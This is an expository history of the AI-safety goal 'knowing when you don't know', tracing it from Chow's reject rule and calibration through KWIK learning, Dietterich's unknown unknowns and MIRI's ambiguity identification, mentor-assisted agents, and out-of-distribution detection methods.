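# "Knowing when you don't know" in AI safety: the history of a phrase and its meanings

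## Before deep learning: declining to answer, calibration and the KWIK learner (to 2008)

"Knowing when you don't know" is a goal that researchers set for AI systems. A system meets it if it can tell the cases it will probably get right from those it will probably get wrong, and treats them differently. Close variants include "know what they don't know" and "knows what it knows". Learning theorists, safety researchers and language model developers all use the phrase, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

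Declining to answer is appealing because machine-learning systems ordinarily make a prediction every time, even when it is likely to be wrong (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*). A program that reads chest X-rays will return a diagnosis for a badly blurred film as well as a sharp one, and the doctor may have no way to tell whether the diagnosis is reliable. If the program could flag the blurred film, it could withhold a diagnosis or pass the film to a person. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) lists four things a system can do with a doubtful case: give no answer, pass the case to another model, pass it to a human expert, or answer and tell the user how uncertain the answer is.

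A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photos into cats and dogs. It learns from training inputs, for which people have usually supplied the right answers (labels), and its makers then judge it on new test inputs. Many classifiers also give a confidence, which is the probability they assign to their answer being right.

### Chow's reject rule

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation in Pennsylvania, was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. Because of worn print and electrical noise, the signal from a character rarely matched the ideal one, and the worst outcome was a misread digit that nobody noticed. So Chow let the machine reject a character instead of identifying it. A rejected character could be scanned again or sent to a human inspector.

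Chow returned to the problem at IBM in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the paper that later work tends to cite. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, for instance, credits it with the whole cost-based approach. But the 1957 paper already has the costs and the rule. The anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints both papers.

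The rule follows from comparing two prices. Let a right answer cost *c*, a rejection cost *r* and an error cost *e*, with *c* the smallest and *e* the largest. For the input at hand, let *m* be the probability of the likeliest class. If the machine answers with that class, it is right with probability *m* and wrong with probability 1 − *m*, so answering costs on average

*m·c* + (1 − *m*)·*e*.

Declining costs *r*, whatever the input. Answering is therefore the cheaper choice when *m·c* + (1 − *m*)·*e* is less than *r*. Solving for *m* gives

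*m* > 1 − *t*, where *t* = (*r* − *c*) / (*e* − *c*).

The number *t* is the penalty for declining, on a scale where a right answer has a penalty of 0 and an error has a penalty of 1. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, *t* is 0.2 and the machine should answer only when its answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure to point out that the machine only has to determine whether the probability is above 80%, not whether it is 88% or 96%, because it answers in both cases. With only two classes, a *t* above one half means the machine never declines, since the more likely class always has a probability of at least 50%.

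This version penalizes every error equally. Chow's 1957 treatment let the penalties differ, on the grounds that reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

As the confidence threshold for answering rises, the machine gives up more correct answers for each further error it avoids. It would answer inputs right at an 80% threshold correctly four times out of five, so declining them gives up about four correct answers for each error avoided. At a 99% threshold, the ratio is ninety-nine to one. In a 1970 paper, Chow derived this tradeoff as the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections, and noted that it agrees with practical experience, in which eliminating the last few errors takes an excessive number of rejections.

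However, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved a bound that limits the share of inputs the machine declines. Every input it declines at the 80% line had at least a 20% chance of a wrong answer, so the share it declines can be at most five times the share it would get wrong if it had to answer everything. A reader that would misread 2% of characters declines at most 10% of them.

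Chow's 1970 paper shows how to calculate a machine's error rate from its rejections alone. An engineer can move the threshold, count how many characters the machine rejects at each setting, and calculate from those counts how many it misreads. This was attractive because checking the machine's answers meant paying people to inspect characters by hand.

Chow's calculation works only if the probabilities are right. His optimal machine has the right probabilities because its designer knows how often each character occurs and exactly how noise distorts it, but the 1957 paper concedes that realistic noise statistics are usually hard to get. When a system has to estimate the probabilities from data, the estimates contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections,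 and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

One of Chow's own examples shows a second weakness. It has two classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width but different centres. Under Chow's rule, the classifier declines to answer only when a measurement falls within a band around the midpoint between the centres. It answers even for points far beyond both curves, where neither class has ever produced a measurement, and the further out a point lies, the more certain the calculated answer becomes. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs that fall between known classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in training. Chow's rule covers only ambiguity rejection, and novelty rejection became a separate field, out-of-distribution detection.

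Expert systems, 1980s programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, had a related gap. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that these systems' explicit representations of knowledge "often do not specify the limitations of that knowledge". They gave the example of Mycin, a medical program that linked symptoms to diseases without any model of how a disease causes a symptom.

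### Calibration and selective prediction

Chow's rule needs two things from a confidence score, and it is easy to run them together.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, 90% of those it gives at 90%, and so on.

The other is that the score should be lower on the inputs the classifier gets wrong. This is the property that matters for selective prediction, which means answering only some inputs and declining the rest (also called abstention or the reject option). Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers. A good selective predictor makes few errors at high coverage.

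Suppose two classifiers each sort 100 photos of cats and dogs, and each gets 90 right. The first gives 90% confidence on every photo. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the ten errors because it is the same for every photo. Any confidence threshold would accept all 100 answers or none. The second gives 99% confidence on 80 of the photos and gets all of them right. On the other 20 it gives 60% and gets ten right. It is less well calibrated, since its confidence should have been 100% on the 80 and 50% on the 20. Yet if it declines the 20 doubtful photos, it makes no errors on the rest, at 80% coverage.

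We can apply Chow's penalties to this example, with 1 for each error and 0.2 for each photo declined. The first classifier's confidence is always above the 80% threshold, so it answers every time and its ten errors give a penalty of 10. The second declines 20 photos, for a penalty of 4.

So calibration alone is easy to achieve. If tests show that a classifier is right nine times in ten, printing "90%" next to every answer makes it calibrated on inputs like those tested.

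Calibration still matters, because someone has to choose the confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty for declining rises to 0.45, the rule is to answer whenever confidence exceeds 55%. The second classifier now answers its 20 doubtful photos, since it gives them 60%. Ten of those answers are wrong, for a total penalty of 10, when declining all 20 would have incurred a penalty of 9. The classifier's scores put the photos in the right order, but its probabilities were inaccurate, so the threshold calculated from the penalties was wrong, as in the earlier problem with estimated probabilities.

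### The KWIK learner

The methods described so far all accept some rate of error. Chow's 1957 paper also sketches a stricter machine, which identifies a character only if no other character could have produced the signal, and otherwise rejects the signal. This machine never misidentifies a character, but it is practical only if the noise is limited, so that each character can produce some signals that no other character can.

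Half a century later, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), three computer scientists at Rutgers University, built a theory of learning on a similar demand. Their framework, KWIK, is named after the paper's title, *Knows What It Knows*, and the subtitle includes the phrase "self-aware learning". Self-aware here means only that the learner must be able to work out whether the data it has seen so far determine the answer to the next question.

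Their motivating problem is finding the lowest-cost route. An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Each stretch of road is marked with a known list of three numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent does not know the weights. On its first trip it takes the middle path, at a total cost of 13, and learns that a stretch marked [1, 1, 1] has a cost of 3 and one marked [1, 0, 0] has a cost of 1.

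An ordinary learner finds that the weights 1, 1 and 1 fit perfectly. With those weights, both other paths seem to cost 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle path forever. But the true weights are 1, 2 and 0, and the top path costs only 12.

A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the data determine. A stretch marked [0, 1, 1] must cost 2, because its list is the first list minus the second, and 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The top path includes a stretch marked [0, 0, 1]. No combination of the lists the agent has seen yields this one, so its cost could be anything. The agent provisionally assumes the cost is zero, tries the top path, and discovers the lower-cost route. With three unknown weights, an agent that reasons this way can take a wrong path at most three times.

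The general definition describes a game between a learner and an environment. Both know the hypothesis class (the set of possible rules), the largest error allowed in an answer, and the highest allowed probability that the learner fails altogether. The game runs as follows.

1. The environment picks the true rule from the hypothesis class. It may pick the most awkward one.
2. The environment picks an input, again as awkwardly as it likes.
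3. The learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know".
4. If it predicts, the prediction must be accurate to within the first tolerance. A single inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of a failed run must stay below the second tolerance.
5. If it says "I don't know", it gets to observe the output, possibly with noise. Then the game returns to step 2.

A learner could satisfy step 4 by never predicting anything, so the definition also limits the total number of don't-knows over the run. Ideally the limit grows only polynomially as the tolerances tighten and the problem gets bigger.

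Li and colleagues compare this with two older models. In PAC learning ("probably approximately correct", from Valiant in 1984), the learner first receives a batch of labelled examples and must then be accurate on new ones drawn from the same fixed distribution. In the mistake-bound model, from Littlestone in 1987, an adversary picks the inputs and there is no training phase. The learner must answer every input, learns the right answer when it errs, and may make only a limited number of mistakes in total. KWIK also lets an adversary pick the inputs, but it requires accuracy, as PAC does, and limits requests for labels instead of mistakes. Dropping the fixed distribution matters for an agent like the traveller above, whose own choices determine which roads it sees next.

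The enumeration algorithm is the simplest general method when the hypothesis class is finite and observations are noise-free. The learner keeps a list of every rule still consistent with what it has observed. If all these rules predict the same output for a new input, it gives that output. If any two disagree, it answers "I don't know", sees the true output, and removes every rule that predicted something else. Each disagreement removes at least one rule, so with *N* rules the learner answers "I don't know" at most *N* − 1 times.

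Li and colleagues illustrate KWIK learning with the example of a bar. A fight breaks out whenever one regular, the instigator, is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who is who. With ten regulars there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner says "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings. Memorising the outcome for every possible group of drinkers could take 1,024 such evenings, one for each subset of the ten regulars.

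If all ten regulars turn up, the owner can predict peace at once, because the peacemaker must be among them. If only Ann, Bob and Cal come, a fight will follow if the instigator is one of these three and the peacemaker is one of the absent seven. That is true of 21 of the 90 possible assignments of the two roles, and the other 69 lead to peace, so the owner says "I don't know" and waits to see what happens. A fight breaks out, which rules out those 69. The owner can now predict peace for any evening when Ann, Bob and Cal all stay at home, even for groups that have never met before, because the instigator must be one of the three. But if they come back with Dee, the answer is "I don't know" again, because Dee is the peacemaker in 3 of the 21 remaining assignments.

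The owner had to decline that evening even though 18 of the 21 assignments implied a fight, because KWIK takes no account of majorities. An owner who was allowed to make mistakes could go with the majority every time. Each mistake would then eliminate at least half of the remaining assignments, so there could be at most six mistakes. The owner who must never be wrong is instead guaranteed to say "don't know" at most 89 times.

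For some classes, a learner that must never err may have to say "I don't know" far more often than a mistake-bound learner errs. Take rules of the form "sound the alarm if this condition holds and that one holds and that one", built from *n* yes-or-no variables. A mistake-bound learner can guess "no alarm" whenever it is unsure, and will find the rule after at most *n* + 1 mistakes. Most of its guesses are right, and only the wrong ones count. A KWIK learner must instead keep saying "I don't know" until it has proof, and a case of "no alarm" shows only that some condition failed, not which. Li and colleagues put the number of don't-knows it may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2). With 40 variables, that is about a million don't-knows, compared with at most 41 mistakes. Any KWIK learner, however, can become a mistake-bound learner with the same limit by guessing where it would have declined.

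Noise also increases the number of don't-knows. If the learner has to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, to within five percentage points and with at most a 5% chance of failure, the paper's bound is 738 don't-knows, one for each toss it needs to observe. But a learner can still need only a few don't-knows when the hypothesis class is infinite. When the task is to give the distance from any point on a plane to a hidden point, three are enough, because three distances determine where the hidden point is. After two don't-knows, the learner can already answer correctly for every point on the line through the two points it has seen.

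Li and colleagues built KWIK for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, rather than for AI safety. They wanted to isolate what made certain exploration algorithms efficient. One of these, Rmax, tracks which consequences of its actions it has estimated accurately and steers the agent towards those it has not. The paper's closest remark to safety is that explicit predictions of certainty can be very useful when mistakes have serious consequences. Alignment researchers later borrowed the framework for that reason, along with its assumption that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. But they wanted roughly the opposite behaviour from it. The traveller in the route problem treats an unknown road as free, which gives it a reason to try the road, whereas a cautious designer would want the agent to stop and ask first.

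## The phrase becomes a safety goal: Dietterich's unknown unknowns (2016–2017)

In 2016 Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, gave the presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society. He published it as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017). AI was moving into driving, surgery, stock trading, power grids and weapons, where a mistake can kill people or cause a financial disaster. Dietterich argued that it was not yet robust enough for such work.

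The main distinction in the address is between known unknowns, which are uncertain things that the system's model represents, and unknown unknowns, which are aspects of the world missing from the model. A diagnostic program that gives a patient a 30% chance of flu is dealing with a known unknown. If the patient has a disease that isn't on the program's list, that disease is an unknown unknown. The program assigns it no probability and divides the full 100% among the diseases on the list. The wording was already famous because Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, had used it in 2002 while answering a question about Iraq's weapons.

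Dietterich divided the history of AI in the same terms. From 1958 to 1984, the period of the known knowns, researchers worked on problems such as chess and theorem proving. The rules and the board contain everything a chess program needs, so any uncertainty about the best move comes only from unfinished calculation. The period of the known unknowns began around 1980, when researchers took up problems like medical diagnosis and developed probabilistic methods for them. Dietterich believed a third period, of the unknown unknowns, had now begun.

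One reason not to rely on a complete model is that nobody can build one. AI researchers had long had names for two of the obstacles. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action depends on. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also won't start if there is a potato in the tailpipe. The ramification problem is that nobody can list every consequence of an action.

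Dietterich added that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. In his rough summary of learning theory, the error rate is proportional to the model's complexity divided by the amount of training data. A model ten times as complex therefore needs about ten times as much data to keep the same error rate, and a complete model would need an enormous amount.

### The insects and the letters

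Dietterich's main example came from his own research group at Oregon State. The US Environmental Protection Agency monitors streams by surveying the insects in them, and experts have to identify each specimen at least to the level of genus, which is slow. The researchers trained a vision system on images of 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, and it did well on new images of the same groups. But the nets that collect the insects also pick up leaves, twigs and other creatures. Training had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, one for each insect group, so the system would label any image, even one of a twig, as one of the 54 groups.

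Some strange objects fell near the boundaries between regions, where confidence is low, so a threshold like Chow's would reject them. But when the group tried such a rule, the equal error rate was above 20%. This means that at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20% of the images from the 54 groups and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects as insects it recognised. At a rate of 20%, a sample of 900 familiar insects and 100 other objects would lose 180 of the insects and still include 20 of the other objects.

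The group then tried putting a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector compares each input with the training examples and rejects it if it is too unusual. Dietterich tested it on a standard dataset of letters. The detector learned only from As and Bs and had to separate new As and Bs from the letters C to Z. It did better than a method based on confidence in the classifications, but it had to reject 50% of the familiar letters to miss fewer than 5% of the unfamiliar ones.

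Detection is easier for a system that can wait. It can compare its latest hundred inputs with the hundred before them and look for a shift, rather than judging each input by itself. But it then detects the change about a hundred inputs late, which may be too late for a self-driving car.

### Robustness without noticing

Detecting model failures was only one of eight ideas in the address. Four of them concern known unknowns:

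- optimising against an imaginary adversary who may alter the model's numbers within a fixed budget;
- penalising complex rules during learning (regularisation);
- planning for the worst outcomes instead of the average one;
- drawing conclusions that hold across a range of probabilities.

Planning for bad outcomes can make up for an inaccurate model. Suppose an agent chooses the plan with the best average over its worst 10% of outcomes. It would choose the same plan if an adversary could multiply the model's probability for any course of events by up to ten. But an event with a probability of zero would still have a probability of zero after multiplication, so this kind of caution does not extend to unknown unknowns.

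Dietterich offered the other four ideas for unknown unknowns. Detection is the only one in which the system notices its own ignorance. The other three aim for a system that can cope without noticing it. Causal models should transfer better to new settings, where correlations may break down. Portfolios combine several methods in case one fails. Developers can also expand the model, though everything they add may introduce an error.

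His example of a portfolio is SATzilla, a program for satisfiability problems, which require finding values for a set of true-or-false variables that meet a list of constraints. Different solvers suit different problems, and it is hard to predict which will suit a new one. SATzilla first gives two solvers a few seconds each. If both fail, it measures 48 features of the problem and uses them to pick one of seven solvers for the remaining time. On a benchmark of 1,490 problems, with 20 minutes for each, it solved 92%, compared with 80% for the best single solver.

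SATzilla gets this result without representing uncertainty about which solver to choose. Dietterich pointed out that it does benefit from a solver's ability to detect when it has found a solution. An insect classifier has no comparable way to check its answer, so the example doesn't show that a portfolio of classifiers would do as well.

### Two safety agendas

Also in 2016, two groups of researchers included recognizing ignorance in their lists of AI safety problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five problems they thought were ready for experiments. One was what happens when a system's inputs come from a different population than its training examples. They wanted a model that often does well on such inputs and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. In their running example, an office-cleaning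 robot that has never seen a pet tries to wash one with soap. Some of them had run into the problem in their own work on speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings were confidently wrong about noisy ones.

Some of the methods that Amodei and colleagues discuss can estimate a system's error rate on a batch of unlabelled inputs, but can't tell whether it is wrong on a particular one. Suppose two equally accurate programs answer the same yes-or-no questions, do better than chance, and make their mistakes independently. If they agree on 82% of the questions, each must be right 90% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. As with Chow's calculation from rejections, nobody has to check an answer. But two programs trained on the same clean recordings may well make the same mistakes on noisy ones, and their agreement would then make both look more accurate than they are.

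Amodei and colleagues also proposed an experiment in training a speech system on a standard dataset so that its confidence is well calibrated even on noisy and accented speech. The transcriptions could be poor, as long as the confidence was correspondingly low.

The other agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, called the problem inductive ambiguity identification. The goal is a system that detects when its training data do not settle the answer, and asks the user only then. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk about the agenda, gives the example of a classifier that learns about cats only from pictures of house cats and dogs. The classifier may have no way to infer from these that wild cats are also cats. Ideally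 it would flag a picture of a wild cat as ambiguous, and its developers could then supply the missing examples.

Taylor and colleagues also retell a well-known parable about a US Army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but was actually distinguishing sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They add a similar story from Dietterich, whose laboratory once trained a classifier to identify bugs on microscope slides. It was remarkably accurate because it could use the size of the bubbles in the slides. Bubble size varied from day to day, and the laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days.

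Taylor and colleagues considered their problem the same technical challenge as the one in "Concrete Problems", but they set a stricter standard. They had in mind guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. A method that gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one 95% of the time was not good enough for them, because a single error could be disastrous. That led them to KWIK, which treats even one inaccurate answer as a failure.

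### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A KWIK learner answers only when all the rules it still considers plausible give the same label. If one rule sorts photographs by type of tank and another by brightness, they give different labels to an American tank in sunshine, and the learner asks for the correct one. Taylor and colleagues wanted this behaviour.

However, the guarantee assumes that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. MIRI objected that in reality it won't be, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner and the universe is too large to fit.

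The bar example from the KWIK paper can show what goes wrong. Suppose the fights are caused by the local football team losing, not by any of the regulars. On the night of a defeat, a fight breaks out while Ann, Bob and Cal are in the bar. Every hypothesis the owner has left blames one of those three, so the owner predicts peace whenever all three are away. Then the team loses on an evening when they are away, and there is another fight. The owner had no reason to say "I don't know", because the remaining hypotheses all agreed. The fight shows that they were all wrong, but only after the owner has made a wrong prediction, which a KWIK learner must never do.

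So KWIK deals with ignorance about which hypothesis is right. Dietterich's unknown unknowns are outside all of the hypotheses.

A bigger hypothesis class would help, but Taylor and colleagues noted that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets. A 2011 variant called agnostic KWIK allows for some cases in which the truth is outside the class, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, even when the rules are simple weighted sums. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that even if the class contains every possible computer program, a learner with finite data can only choose among programs up to a certain length, and the one that describes nature may be longer.

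MIRI was exploring a weaker assumption. The learner starts with a probability for each possible rule. These probabilities may be wrong, but they must contain a "grain of truth", which means that every rule gets at least a fixed fraction of the probability it should have. If the fraction is a hundredth, a rule that should get 20% must get at least 0.2%. Early results suggested that a learner could do well under this assumption in at least some tasks. The assumption still fails if the learner gives the true rule no probability.

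### The other "unknown unknowns"

Some researchers were using Dietterich's term for something else. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) followed a 2015 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost in which unknown unknowns are errors that a model makes with high confidence, and known unknowns are errors it makes with low confidence.

The two definitions can give different results for the same case. Lakkaraju and colleagues imagine a classifier whose training pictures show black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour separates the two animals perfectly in these pictures, so the classifier may rely on it and label a white dog a cat with high confidence. The white dog is an unknown unknown by their definition. But the classifier also has information about whiskers and nose shape, so a correct rule may well be among its hypotheses. A KWIK learner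 that considered both the colour rule and the whisker rule would get a different label for the white dog from each, and would ask for the correct one.

A twig in the insect net can be the opposite case. The insect system has no class for twigs, so a twig is an unknown unknown in Dietterich's sense, however confident the system is. But if the system calls it a stonefly with only 30% confidence, Lakkaraju and colleagues would count the error as a known unknown.

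A confidence score can't reveal confident errors, so Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on people to find them. Their method groups similar inputs that a model labelled with high confidence, then asks a person for the true label of one input from each group. The total number of questions is fixed, and the method uses the rest mainly on groups where errors are turning up, while still trying the others occasionally. The developers learn what the model doesn't know, but the model's confidence doesn't change.

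### Agents that ask for help

An agent that acts in the world may discover its errors too late to correct them. If one of two actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, an agent that can only learn by trying has to guess. Researchers have therefore studied agents that can ask a mentor, usually a person, for help. Their theories include two responses to the objection about missing hypotheses.

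One response is to make the hypothesis class enormous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that considers every computable model of the world and gives each a probability. It takes the most probable models until they add up to, say, 95%, and chooses the plan that does best in the worst case among them. If following the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst case, it lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought to forbid that event. The true world must still be among the agent's models, but with a class this large that is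 a mild assumption. No real computer could run the agent as defined.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, relied on similarity instead. They assumed that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More exactly, copying the mentor's action reduces safety by at most *L* × *d*, where *d* is the distance between the two situations and *L* is a constant the agent doesn't need to know. The agent can then ask for help when nothing in its experience is close enough to the current situation.

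Plaut and colleagues want their agent to keep the overall chance of catastrophe low, which is harder than being safe on average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. They proved that similarity is not enough in general. In the worst case, an agent either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can succeed if it has a set of candidate strategies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. With enough time, its total added risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help then both fall towards zero. The agent therefore still needs a hypothesis class, but one that describes the mentor rather than the world.

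*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only worlds with a finite number of situations, where an agent could eventually ask about every one.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a later result for an agent that has no mentor but can fall back on a safe action. The agent starts with situations close to its training and moves further away only as far as it can without risking a very serious error. This works if the rewards change gradually with distance. A related question about human oversight of AI is whether an oversight method can decline unsafe questions and still guarantee a limit on how much worse the results are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* lists this question as open.

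These theorems have the agent judge similarity instead of searching for the true hypothesis, and they assume its judgement is perfect. Plaut calls that assumption unrealistic, and an experiment by his group suggests how unrealistic it is. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran to the right-hand wall anyway. The group let the agent hand control to an expert player whenever a detector flagged the situation as unfamiliar. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than a policy of asking for help at random at the start of a level.

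Two simpler methods did best. One asked for help when the agent's most probable action had a low probability. The other ignored the situation and asked with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that took a long time would probably end up asking. But the second method only works because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall had killed the agent, help would often have come too late.

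## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Hendrycks's "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2016–2026)

Dietterich wanted systems that could notice inputs outside their model. By 2016 the leading classifiers for images and speech were neural networks, which attach a probability to every answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well that probability alone could be used to detect errors and unfamiliar inputs.

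### The highest class probability

A neural classifier turns its input into a list of numbers called features, which respond to patterns such as an edge or a patch of fur. For each class, its last layer computes a weighted sum of the features, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The detector flags the input if the highest probability falls below a threshold.

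This is Chow's rule, except that the probabilities come from a network and may be badly wrong. Exponentiating the logits turns small differences between them into large differences in probability. With two classes, a difference of 1 between the logits gives 73% confidence, and a difference of 5 gives over 99%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

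However, the network usually gave real digits even higher confidence, so its confidence could still help distinguish noise from digits. The usual measure of how well a detector does this is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC for noise against digits was 0.90, so the confidence scores mostly ranked digits above noise even though they were wrong as probabilities.

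The method was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs that resembled familiar ones. When it was applied to a program trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, it detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but words from blogs, whose prose is closer to a newspaper's, with an AUROC of only 0.61.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". In one comparison in *GHOST* (2025), their baseline still had a higher AUROC than four of seven newer detectors.

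Researchers also began to study the inaccurate probabilities themselves. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a modern 110-layer one. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. One reason is that training rewards a network for putting more probability on the right label, so even after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

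Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number, which the developers choose using examples held back from training. This changes the model's confidence but not its answers. The method assumes that future inputs will come from the same population as those examples, so the corrected confidence may still be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

Another approach is to train the network on some unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained networks to assign equal probability to every class when given images from a large, varied collection of outliers. For a network with 200 classes of photographs, this raised the baseline's average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.92. The test images came from different collections than the outliers. For example, a network that read house numbers was trained with only natural photographs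 as outliers, but could then detect emojis as unfamiliar. Images distorted with noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorised what the noise looked like.

### Distance between features

Even with accurate probabilities, Chow's rule never declines an input for being far from the training data. A detector based on distance can decline such inputs. The best-known version, the Mahalanobis method, averages the training examples' features just before the last layer for each class, then measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest average. Distance counts for more in directions where the training examples vary little.

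The results of distance methods vary widely. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) describes an electronic nose that identifies plant diseases by smell. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.971 on this task, well above softmax confidence. But *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), which reviews progress since the 2016 address, reports a test in which a network trained to recognize 80 classes of images had to detect 20 new ones. Two other distance methods scored 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing, while the highest logit did best, at 0.72.

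Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.971 can raise many false alarms. At a threshold where the electronic nose flagged 5% of familiar samples, it caught 87% of unfamiliar ones. If ten samples in a thousand were unfamiliar, it would flag about nine of them, along with about 50 of the 990 familiar ones. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

### How "Unsolved Problems" divides the goal

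*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a new research agenda. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of its four authors, had also worked on "Concrete Problems", which called for a model that does well on unfamiliar inputs and knows when it is doing badly. The new agenda separates these goals, placing the first under robustness and the second under monitoring. Its other two areas are alignment, which means giving systems the right objectives, and systemic safety, which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks.

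"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" discusses unknown unknowns under robustness. One example is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Another is a stop sign, which a driver should ignore if it is printed on a shirt or if a traffic officer is holding it upside down. The paper suggests stress tests, more unusual training data and systems that adapt to change. These are all meant to help a system cope with unusual cases, whether or not it recognises them as unusual.

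The phrase "knowing when you don't know" might cover three separate items within monitoring. One is anomaly detection, in which a detector warns the people who run a system, much like an alarm in a nuclear power plant. It must rarely give false alarms, or the operators will start to ignore it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want it to catch misuse, since malicious users have a reason to try new methods. A system that helps with a new kind of cyberattack may be doing the task very well, so ignorance isn't the problem in that case.

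The agenda's next item, calibration, concerns what people, rather than models, need to know. "Human monitors need to know when to trust a deployed ML system" and when to override it, or they may defer to it too much. A model can help by indicating its "domain of competence", the set of inputs it can handle. Calibration alone would not show a monitor which answers to override, as with the classifier that gives 90% confidence on every photo. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" considers calibration harder on data unlike the training data.

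The last item is honesty, meaning that a model's outputs should represent its understanding "or lack thereof". Honesty is separate from calibration because language models sometimes give worse answers than they could.

In a lecture the same year, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) divided the methods differently. He classed calibration and rejection as methods for a closed world, where every input belongs to a known class, and anomaly detection as a method for the open world.

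### Why detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, proposed that the highest logit works better than distance because the network mainly detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They trained a network on six classes of images and then showed it four new ones. Training had pulled the known classes away from the centre of the feature space into separate clusters, while most of the new images stayed near the centre and so were not outliers. But each new image strongly activated only about six features, compared with about ten for known images, which made its logits lower.

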